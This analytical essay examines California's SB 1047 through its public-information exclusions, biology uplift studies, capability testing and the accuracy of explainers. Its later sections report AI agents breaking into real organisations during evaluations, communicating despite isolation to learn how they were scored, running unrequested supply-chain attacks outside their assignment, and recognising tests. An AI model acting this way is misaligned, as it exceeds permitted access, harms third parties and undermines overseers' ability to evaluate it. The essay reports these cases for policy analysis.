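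The example was poorly chosen, because the clause on crimes committed by a model acting autonomously required at least $500 million in damage, which one robot with a knife is unlikely to cause. But the committee had noticed a real problem. Suppose a model that manages a dam opens the floodgates on its own initiative and does $1 billion of damage. A dishonest employee could have done the same by turning a key, so the damage is arguably no harder to cause without the model. In this case, though, no employee wanted to cause it. Comparing a model with other tools makes much less sense when the model itself starts the harm than when a person is choosing between them.

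On 20 June the committee replaced the clause with one that excluded only harm from information that a model outputs, "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible". Opening a dam's floodgate isn't outputting information, so the resulting harm would count. According to the committee, Wiener and the sponsors had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere.

The committee called its solution "imperfect" and gave two reasons. One concerned Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. The committee worried that advanced AI would in effect receive the same protection. The comparison is loose, because a model composes its own text rather than displaying other people's, and because the exclusion did not affect liability under other laws. Still, a developer would have had no responsibility under the bill for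 a model that repeated dangerous material from the web.

The other reason was that the material on the web might have come from an advanced AI. Suppose one company's model generates a new method of attack, a user posts it on a forum, and a second company's model repeats it. The second company is excused because the method is now publicly accessible. The first company could claim the same excuse each time its own model repeats the method after that.

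The California Legislature's final text narrowed the exclusion to information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. A company therefore couldn't cite a competitor's covered model as the public source. It could still argue that a forum post containing a model's answer was a separate public source, because the post isn't itself a model, but a court might instead trace the answer back to the model that produced it.

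Models too small to be covered counted as other sources, and Mowshowitz noted that in 2024 this included every existing model. Such a comparison can miss a large increase in danger that arrives in small steps. Suppose eight small models appear one after another, and each reveals enough to raise an amateur's chance of success by 10% over the one before. Together they more than double it, since 1.1^8 is about 2.1. If a covered model then reveals only what the eighth did, it adds nothing, so the exclusion applies.

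### When every fact is public but the plan is not

Suppose a dangerous project depends on forty facts, all in published papers. A specialist knows which papers to read, how the facts fit together and which papers contain mistakes. An amateur with a search engine can open any of the papers but doesn't know that they matter, while a covered model gives the amateur the finished plan.

Under the 5 June text, this was a hazardous capability because the amateur would find the project much harder without the model. A specialist would gain little, but the text required only that somebody could use the model in this way.

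Under the 20 June text, whether the harm counts depends on what "information" means. The harm doesn't count if the word refers to the forty facts, which are all public, but it does if the word refers to the plan, which nobody has published. The second reading is better because the clause concerned what a model "outputs", and this model outputs a plan. Still, a developer's lawyer would have had a respectable argument for the first.

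The reference to an ordinary person in the final text makes that argument weaker. A fact that only a specialist would know to look for is hardly accessible to an ordinary person in any reasonable sense. Mowshowitz's list of the August amendments obscured this. It described the clause as exempting harms that "could have been caused by publicly available information", which would excuse the developer here, because a specialist could have caused the harm from the papers alone. (The list also presented the exemption as new in August, when the committee had introduced it in June.)

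| Text | The model assembles a plan from public facts | The model causes harm on its own initiative | A competitor's dangerous model gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Counts | Might not count | No excuse |
| 20 June | Probably counts | Counts | Possible excuse |
| Final text | Very probably counts | Counts | No excuse, unless the answer is also online |

In 2025, SB 53 used clearer wording. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it exempted information "in substantially the same form as a publicly available source". That exemption wouldn't cover a plan drawn from forty papers, because the plan isn't in the same form as any of them.

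SB 1047's final text contained another comparison with what would have happened otherwise, because the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Mowshowitz took "materially" to mean a significant contribution that changed the outcome. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explained that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. The amateur with the finished plan could not have, but a specialist who used the model to save a week of reading probably could have, and then the developer would not be responsible.

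If a court applied that question strictly, companies could again use the excuse about competitors. When two companies' models both provide the plan, each company can say that the attacker would have used the other company's model.

None of these clauses in the final text met the demand that developers have no duties for a model no better than a search engine. The limited duty exemption had come close, but after legislators removed it on 20 June, the comparison mattered only for deciding which risks a developer had to guard against. Opponents who wanted harmless models exempted therefore had a better case in August than in May.

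### The studies of January 2024

Researchers can measure what a model adds by running an *uplift study*. They give one group internet access and another group internet access plus a model, set both the same task, and compare the results.

The research organisation RAND and OpenAI each published such a study on biological weapons in January 2024. According to Kapoor and colleagues, both found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues added that information might not be the main obstacle, and that intervening at a later stage might be more effective.

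Both studies were about planning and finding information. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, contrast them with tests of whether people can do the laboratory work, which were rare and very small before theirs.

Opponents of SB 1047 could cite the January studies as the best evidence that the danger was speculative. Supporters could answer that the studies tested models far below the bill's threshold, and that finding "no significant increase" doesn't rule out an increase.

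A small study can miss a real doubling in the success rate. Suppose 5 of 50 people succeed using only the internet, and 10 of another 50 succeed with a model. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. By convention, researchers call a result significant only when chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so they would report no significant difference. To tell a real doubling from luck, they would need many more people or a task at which more people succeed.

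A non-significant result is informative if it comes with a range of plausible effects. If the range runs from a 5% decrease to a 5% increase, the model probably doesn't matter much. If it runs from a large decrease to a large increase, the study has hardly narrowed down the model's effect.

Supporters overstated the evidence too. In *Setting the Record Straight*, published in August 2024, the co-sponsor Encode Justice told members of Congress that AI systems "have already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". The sentence doesn't compare this assistance with what the same person could have found online, and a library would also provide practical assistance in that sense. Under the bill that Encode Justice was defending, help counts only if people can't easily get it elsewhere, and the two January studies had found no significant effect on that question.

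### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners carry out laboratory work, not only plan it. From June to August 2025, they ran a randomised trial in a Massachusetts laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

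An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to detect dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions. The staff gave safety training and a short course on using AI, but no help with the tasks. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

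The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The table also shows the results for one of those tasks, growing cells, and the rates that people predicted beforehand.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Prediction used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Prediction by specialists and skilled forecasters | 12% | 27% |
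| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people with near-full attendance | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, but there were only nine successes in total, so the difference means very little. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

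Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial expecting many more people to succeed. They calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against the large effect its planners had expected, but it would probably have missed a moderate one, such as a doubling of the odds.

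Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI were more successful at growing cells, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among those who attended nearly every session, but one significant result among several comparisons isn't strong evidence. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

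The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, a step they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 out of 1,000 beginners could complete those tasks with the internet alone, about 87 could with AI, but the true number might be from about 45 to 155.

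It is unclear from the bill's text whether that would have been enough. The spring version applied to harm that was "significantly" more difficult to cause without the model, but it set no numerical threshold, and in law the word means "considerably" rather than "by more than chance would explain". A rise from 66 to 87 might not have qualified, though a developer would have found a rise to 155 much harder to dismiss.

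For manual skills, the trial somewhat supports the comparison with a search engine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because people learn such skills better by watching than by reading. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and a beginner may not notice. Heavier users of AI were no more successful at growing cells than lighter users. The models may have had little to offer, or beginners may not have known how to get good answers from them.

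The trial left out two large obstacles, obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. It also simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since models and people's skill in using them continue to improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

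*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based work. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did coding tasks, usually one each. Such a study can measure whether AI helps beginners answer difficult questions, but not whether they could then do the work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suspected that standard biology tests exaggerate how much AI would help a beginner, because specialists write the questions in technical language that a beginner wouldn't know how to use.

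### Precautionary ratings

Companies have had to decide on safeguards without waiting for conclusive trials. In July 2025, while Hong and colleagues were still running their trial, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk as a precaution. It applied the stricter safeguards that go with that rating, though it hadn't established that the system could really help a beginner make a weapon. Such a rating is evidence only that the developer couldn't rule the danger out.

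The experts whom Newsom convened after the veto wrote that evidence of models contributing to novices' ability to make such weapons had grown even since March 2025. The California State Senate quoted the passage in a press release on SB 53. The trial's results, published in February 2026, suggest that the models of summer 2025 still had a modest effect on hands-on work.

A model might help well-resourced attackers as well as beginners. In its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help such attackers, but judged that the model had not reached Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. SB 1047's exclusion for public information would have given a developer little protection in such a case, because a well-funded laboratory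 can often find information that is out of reach for "an ordinary person". The developer would have had to argue instead that attackers with that much money and expertise would have succeeded without the model.

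## Whether dangerous capabilities could be tested for

SB 1047 required developers to test covered models for the ability to cause critical harm, but let developers choose the tests. In August 2024, opponents in Congress argued that the science of such testing was too immature to support a law, and that the dangers were hypothetical. Supporters replied that the large laboratories had already promised to run the tests.

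A promise to run a test doesn't show that the test works, but even a poor test can find some dangers. Suppose that 10 out of 100 new models have a dangerous capability, and that a test detects it half the time and never raises a false alarm. The test finds five dangerous models that would otherwise have been missed. The other 95 models pass, and five of those are dangerous. A pass therefore gives little reassurance, since it lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 5%.

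A weak test does harm if a company treats a pass as a reason to drop precautions it would otherwise have taken. The quality of the tests therefore mattered more for what a developer could conclude from a good result than for whether it should test at all.

### The letters from Congress

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill "significantly underdeveloped" in a 7 August letter that the committee's Democrats published. Lofgren and seven other Californian Democrats wrote to Newsom on 15 August that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024).

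People who worked on the problem said similar things. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the industry's practices as still evolving. In December 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US AI Safety Institute, said it was hard to recommend safeguards "when we don’t actually know which ones work", as Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Is Hard to Steer With Science in Flux* (2024) reported. But Kelly was talking about safeguards, and a developer can discover that a model is dangerous without knowing how to make it safe. Under SB 1047, that developer would have had to withhold the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

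Lofgren's own example was less convincing. She wrote that developers lacked the standardised evaluations needed to confirm "that an AI system could cause" a critical harm. Confirming that a model could cause such harm is easier than confirming that it could not. If a model takes over a realistic copy of a power company's network, its developer has learned a great deal, even if the test is not standardised.

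On 19 August Lofgren and Anna Eshoo wrote to the Assembly's Speaker that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". In a footnote to that letter, also published by House Science Committee Democrats, they said that statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities in language models, meaning abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. They cited a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

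The paper makes a narrower argument, that many sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%. The chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 59%, which looks like a leap even though the underlying improvement was gradual. But the model's new ability to do the sum is real. Many attacks are also all-or-nothing, since an intruder who fails at the last step gets nothing, so the sudden rise may be what matters for safety.

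The lawmakers also called the dangers the bill addressed hypothetical. That was fair for the models of 2024, but the bill was aimed at larger models still to come. Even the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had backed SB 1047, later called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but warned that the consequences could be catastrophic.

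In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren said that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data". SB 1047 would have produced some of that data by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

### What the laboratories had promised

Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July that the companies the bill would cover "have already publicly committed to perform this safety testing", citing commitments made to the White House. His *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent to Lofgren on 11 August, also cited commitments that companies had made in Seoul that May.

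In July 2023, seven AI companies told the White House that they would test models internally and externally before release, including for biological and cyber risks. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks setting out when a model's risks would be intolerable and what they would do then. But the White House commitments did not specify what results a model needed to pass, and the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds. The companies had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks, so in August 2024 outsiders could not yet examine the testing methods that several of them had promised.

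The privacy committee had been more careful in June, saying that the bill's risk assessments resembled "procedures these developers already claim to implement". This wording left open whether the developers carried out those procedures, and how well.

Wiener's better argument for turning the promises into law was that companies might abandon them when their leaders changed or competition grew. That argument doesn't depend on the quality of the tests, and later events support it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic kept testing its models, but it gave up one of the consequences that a bad result was supposed to have.

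### What NIST had published

Lofgren also wrote that the bill required companies "to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that this guidance did not yet exist. Encode Justice called both claims false in *Setting the Record Straight*.

"Adhere" was too strong a word for the 3 July text, which Lofgren was writing about. The bill had referred to NIST's guidance since the spring, but when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised developers' obligations under the June rewrite, it listed no duty to follow that guidance. In the August text, according to Mowshowitz, developers "shall consider" guidance from NIST, the US AI Safety Institute and other reputable bodies.

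The bill still required developers to consider guidance. A company that read NIST's advice, rejected one recommendation because it had a harder test of its own, and recorded its reasons would have complied, but one that never read the advice would not have. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care might also have considered NIST's recommendations, even though they weren't binding. But Lofgren was wrong to write that the bill based its liability provisions on this guidance, because liability came from breaching the bill's own duties.

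NIST had published two relevant documents in July 2024. One, a profile of the risks of generative AI, was final and listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among its concerns. The other, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, dealt more directly with the bill's subject but was a draft for public comment. It advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, and to measure and manage that risk before release.

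Wiener acknowledged that NIST had not issued final guidance and called the document a "detailed draft". Encode Justice said that NIST had "released guidance" without mentioning its status. Lofgren was wrong that no guidance existed, but she was right that developers lacked a standard set of tests with a passing score, which neither document supplied. The L.A. Area Chamber (2024) repeated her claim on 9 August but garbled it, so that it read as if NIST itself did not exist.

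Wiener argued that a law could refer to standards that were still developing and improve as they did, and that waiting for complete clarity would mean never passing a law. The first argument is persuasive, because the bill named no particular test that might have become obsolete. But because of that flexibility, the first developers to comply would have had little guidance on how much testing was enough.

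### How a test worked in 2024

By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework for testing their most capable models. The frameworks differed in detail but used much the same procedure. A company described a danger, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack with little human help, and chose a level of ability that would call for stronger precautions. Because nobody could safely test a real attack, staff wrote substitute tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer. They then tried to get the model's best performance by giving it software tools, letting it try repeatedly or training away its refusals, a process called *elicitation*, and compared the result with the chosen level.

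Outside organisations did some of this testing. METR, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether models could carry out long tasks on their own. Governments also set up several bodies for this purpose, including the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). NIST launched the American institute in November 2023, according to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *FINDINGS RECOMMENDATIONS AI Safety* (2024).

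The UK institute published results for five unnamed models in May 2024. Several solved simple hacking challenges written for secondary-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Two completed short tasks, such as easy programming problems, when run as agents (systems that take a series of actions using tools), but none could plan and carry out more complex tasks. The institute also found that basic tricks could get past the safeguards of all five.

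These results gave a rough level of ability to compare later models with, and they showed that a developer could not rely on refusals. They could not show that a model lacked an ability, because a model may also fail a task when testers prompt it badly or don't provide a tool it needs.

GPT-4's system card reported in 2023 that the model was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without help, in tests without fine-tuning for those tasks. Encode Justice pointed out in August 2024 that researchers had since turned GPT-4 into a system with "rudimentary web-hacking capabilities". The hacking result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because the tasks were different, but testers who had tried only the plain model would have underestimated what it could do with tools.

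A much later test gives a cleaner measure of the effect. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. The puzzles don't test dangerous capabilities, but a tester who used only the standard software would have thought the model couldn't do more than a third of the test.

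Supporters of the bill sometimes forgot that tests can miss dangerous capabilities. In July, Wiener defended the compute threshold by writing that it excluded models "that we know, based on current evidence, lack the ability to cause critical harm", and noted that companies had tested the existing models for highly hazardous capabilities. His conclusion was probably correct, but "know" was too strong because it treated a failure to find danger as proof of safety. Opponents who thought the science was immature should have objected to that claim.

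### Cyberattacks since the veto

In their letter of 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo suggested that the government address chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by controlling the physical tools an attacker needs. That approach would not work for cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer and the skill to use it. Cyberattacks are therefore a better test than these weapons of whether the bill addressed a real risk.

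By April 2026 the UK institute was using a *range*, a simulated computer network, in which a complete attack took 32 steps. Such a test demands much more than a single hacking puzzle. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is

0.9^32 ≈ 3%.

At 98% per step, the chance of completing the attack is about 52%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures only illustrate how a small gain in reliability can turn occasional partial success into a working attack. Counting completed steps is also useful, because a tester who recorded only finished attacks would have seen almost none at 90% and had little warning of the increase. By May 2026, models were improving on the institute's cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend had suggested.

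OpenAI's ratings changed quickly too. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber risk, the first time it had launched a model at that level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the higher "Critical" level. The 2025 version of its framework had reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

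A company's rating of its own model isn't independent evidence, and the company may have commercial reasons to describe the model as formidable. But the UK institute also tested a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people then install.

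These findings are strong evidence against the claim that testing for dangerous capabilities was pointless. The tests distinguished one model from its predecessor, and OpenAI restricted access to Astra based on its assessment. The findings also make it hard to call the ability to attack well-defended systems hypothetical, though nobody has yet used such a model to cause a catastrophe of the size the bill described.

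### Agents that left the test

METR measures a model's autonomy by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that an AI system would do serious damage by itself, because the leading models could rarely work for long without going wrong.

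In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was among the organisations that had asked Wiener to change SB 1047. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

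The intrusion was far smaller than a critical harm, but AI systems had attacked a real company without authorisation and without being told to. In 2024, opponents had called much less serious scenarios speculative.

It also happened at a stage when SB 1047 would have required less of the developer. The duty to assess a model's dangers exempted evaluation, since the assessment itself depends on testing the model. The security duty would already have applied, but it dealt mostly with protecting the model from intruders and less with containing the model itself.

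The reporting rule might have applied, because the June text's definition of a safety incident included a covered model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the incident qualified, OpenAI would have had 72 hours, until about 23 July, to tell the Attorney General. Its lawyers could have argued that an attack on a company hosting AI models didn't increase the risk of critical harm, and the bill was unclear on this point.

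### Why a good result is still weak evidence

Anthropic had similar trouble with its own tests. It disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The breaches were evidence of what the models could do, but the earliest dated from April, so an experienced developer had failed for months to notice that its tests were reaching real computers. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations for a time.

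Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from evaluations and from ordinary use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have rated the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only during tests, or perform below its ability on a test of dangerous skills. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will do either, but a developer can no longer assume that it behaves the same way outside tests.

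METR's tasks no longer measure the best models well. In May 2026 the organisation said that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and in June it described its latest figures as not robust. It had also corrected a modelling choice in March, which cut recent values by up to 20%. These problems do not cast doubt on the rise from minutes to hours, but a developer that needed to know whether a model could work unsupervised for two days or two weeks could not have learned it from these tests.

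Tests are sometimes faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. It found that at least 59.4% of these problems had checks that rejected correct answers. The same fault in a test of dangerous skills would make a capable model look safe.

Lofgren's description of the science was therefore more accurate than her conclusion. Testers in 2026 still can't reliably show that a powerful model lacks a dangerous ability, but they have repeatedly shown that models have such abilities, and companies have changed their plans as a result. The supporters' appeal to voluntary promises has become a weaker argument about the tests themselves, because the companies that made those promises later lost control of some of their evaluations.

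California now relies partly on disclosure. The California State Senate presented SB 53 as a law that "codifies these voluntary commitments" to test, but a company can describe a weak test and still comply. The value of the independent assessments under SB 813 will depend on the assessors' access. Assessors who only repeat the developer's test will probably miss any ability the developer missed, but they may find it if they can change the software around the model and read its full records.

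## The explainers, FAQs and line-by-line readings

SB 1047's 5 June text defined 22 terms. To check whether Meta had to be able to shut down a stranger's copy of its model, a reader had to find the duty, look up "full shutdown", and then look up several terms within that definition. Reading an explainer was much quicker, but explainers often drew on different drafts, and many came from supporters or opponents of the bill.

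### Who wrote them

The bill's sponsors published an FAQ, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed*, which answers each common worry in a paragraph or two without quoting the bill. They also wrote the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which goes through the August text in order and gives section numbers, so readers can check the summary against the bill.

The Assembly privacy committee prepared an analysis for the 18 June hearing. On the first page, it identified the version of the bill it was describing. It also explained the main changes it wanted and printed the text with those changes marked. The committee supported the bill and was defending its own amendments, and it told readers that it would "set the record straight" about the bill.

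Mowshowitz, another supporter, wrote much of the line-by-line commentary. In May the magazine Asterisk published a condensed version of an FAQ from his blog, based on the bill's spring text. In June he set out the old and new wording of each amended clause, and in August he read the whole bill again for his guide. Scott Alexander summarised the May article in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* and sorted the objections into reasonable and "dumb" ones.

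Howard, who wanted open release to continue, explained what a model is made of and then asked which of those parts the 5 June text could apply to. The Chamber of Progress collected opponents' quotations on a web page under short headings. Context Fund's impact analysis also relied partly on quotations from critics.

Law firms wrote for clients who wanted to know what the bill would require of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) closely follows the wording of the final text, and Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) cites the numbered definitions in footnotes. Pillsbury (2024) published a longer summary in September. Brookings reviewed the dispute on 27 September, comparing opponents' claims with the version of the bill current when they made them.

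### A copy on a stranger's computer

Suppose again that Meta has published the weights of a covered model and a stranger has downloaded them. The table compares ten explainers' accounts of Meta's duties towards that copy with the version of the bill each described.

| Explainer | Version | Answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, May | Spring | Meta is "off the hook" for shutdown | Defensible, but too certain |
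| Alexander's post | Spring | The bill "specifically says" there is no shutdown duty | Misreading, partly corrected in a footnote |
| Mowshowitz, June | 5 June | No duty to shut it down or report incidents | Right, except perhaps on very large clouds |
| Chamber of Progress, undated | Mostly 5 June | Meta must report safety incidents | Misreading |
| Sponsors' FAQ, undated | Mixed | Meta may publish after testing | Doesn't address shutdown of the copy |
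| Privacy committee, June | 20 June | No shutdown duty | The better reading of unclear wording |
| Sponsors' walkthrough, August | August | No shutdown duty | Correct |
| Mowshowitz's guide, August | August | No shutdown duty | Correct |
| Pillsbury, September | Final | Developers must be able to shut down "the model" | Doesn't specify whose copy |
| Brookings, September | Final | No shutdown duty | Correct |

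Readers could check Mowshowitz's reasoning in May because he printed the whole definition of full shutdown. He argued that if the drafters had meant every copy in existence, they would not have mentioned "custody, control, or possession". This is reasonable, because courts try to give every word of a law some effect. But the clause continued "of a person", which he took to mean the developer without explaining why, and a sceptical reader could disagree.

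Alexander gave a firmer answer with less support. He wrote that the bill "specifically says" the duty covered only copies in the company's possession, but admitted in a footnote that the wording was "a little ambiguous". He relied on Wiener's office, which had told Asterisk that it intended the narrower duty. That statement was good evidence of what Wiener wanted, but it would not have bound a court.

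Alexander also wrote in the footnote that the bill defined "person" to mean a corporation. The definition, as Morgan Lewis later quoted it, begins with "an individual", which includes a stranger with a computer at home. Alexander had therefore left out the part of the definition that mattered most to his question.

On its page, the Chamber of Progress claimed that developers would have to report any safety incident affecting a covered model or "any derivative version" of it. Under that rule, Meta would have to report incidents on computers it could not access. But on 5 June the legislature limited the duty to derivatives the developer controlled. The page quotes other wording added that day, so its author had seen the amended text and either kept an old sentence or ended the quotation too soon.

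According to the sponsors' FAQ, a developer could publish a covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. This was a fair summary of the limited duty exemption, but the answer didn't mention the shutdown provision, which worried open-source developers most.

The law firms' checklists did not help much either. Davis Wright Tremaine and Foley & Lardner both listed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" as a duty, without specifying in that entry which copies it covered. The official digest, reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, adds only "as defined", which refers to the disputed definition.

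Some documents contain mistakes in their summaries that their detailed text avoids. The privacy committee wrote in its summary that the operator of a computing cluster had to be able to shut down resources that a customer was using "to train a covered model". The bill's text, printed later in the same document, has the words "train or operate". The omission matters if the customer is a large company running Meta's model in a rented data centre.

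In their August walkthrough, the sponsors left out the operators' shutdown duty. They also wrote that "the developer" had to give the Attorney General certain records about cloud customers, but that duty belonged to the operator. Pillsbury described the shutdown duty correctly, though its summary was less accurate in other places.

Even the Asterisk article opens by describing a bill that would make companies take steps to "guarantee" the safety of their models, a word supporters objected to when opponents used it.

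### Whether the bill created a new regulator

Mowshowitz also asked in May whether the bill created a new regulatory agency. He answered "No", then wrote in the next sentence that it created the Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology.

He was replying to claims that exaggerated the division's powers. Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, had written that the bill concentrated power, "even military power", in the division. The group also circulated a call to action saying that the division would have "police powers" and could jail developers. Mowshowitz rightly called this false, because the Attorney General would enforce the bill and the division could neither arrest anyone nor block a release. The closest thing to an emergency power in the 5 June text was the division's duty to appoint a committee to advise the Governor on when to declare a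 state of emergency over AI, but the Governor would still have made the decision.

But Chau had also called the division "a new regulatory entity", which was fair. Earlier in his article, Mowshowitz listed the division's guidance as something developers of covered models had to implement. Under the 5 June wording, which the privacy committee printed, a developer without an exemption had to "implement all covered guidance", and its safety protocol had to meet any further criteria that the division set in its guidance. A body that writes rules companies must follow is a regulator, even if someone else takes them to court. Mowshowitz's "No" is defensible only because the division would have been part of an existing department, not a separate agency.

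The Senate Judiciary Committee had put it more plainly in April, when it wrote that the bill "establishes a state entity to oversee" the development of these models. The sponsors' FAQ says that developers disclose their precautions to the Department of Technology and that no government agency has to approve a release, but it never mentions the division.

After the 20 June rewrite, it was hard to deny that the bill would create a regulator. Developers would only have to consider the division's guidance, but the division would have power over the compute thresholds and the accreditation of auditors, and could charge fees to cover its costs. The privacy committee acknowledged that the division would decide which companies the bill covered and "how strictly to enforce compliance".

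The committee's summary listed the fees, the proposed jury instructions and the threshold regulations under the heading of an advisory committee for open-source AI. In the bill's text, the division set the thresholds and charged the fees. Someone who read only the summary could have concluded that open-source advisers would decide which models the bill covered.

In August the legislature cut the division from the bill and gave some of its powers to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency would have been able to update the compute thresholds, issue binding rules on audits and publish voluntary safety guidance, but a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve its regulations and guidance. The sponsors' walkthrough explains this arrangement well, while Mowshowitz's guide and Brookings both simplified it by attributing the agency's work to the board.

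Pillsbury wrongly said that the bill would "establish a Government Operations Agency" and that the agency was a consortium that would plan the public computing cluster. The agency already existed, and the privacy committee had listed it under existing law in June. The consortium was a separate body, as the sponsors explained in their walkthrough.

### Old drafts

Pillsbury's summary also mixed requirements from an old draft with the final text. The firm quoted the final definition of a covered model, including the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, but then wrote that developers must keep users away from a model's "hazardous capabilities" and be able to trace harms back to the user. Legislators had deleted both requirements in June. A client relying on the summary might have thought the bill still required a company to identify everyone who misused its model.

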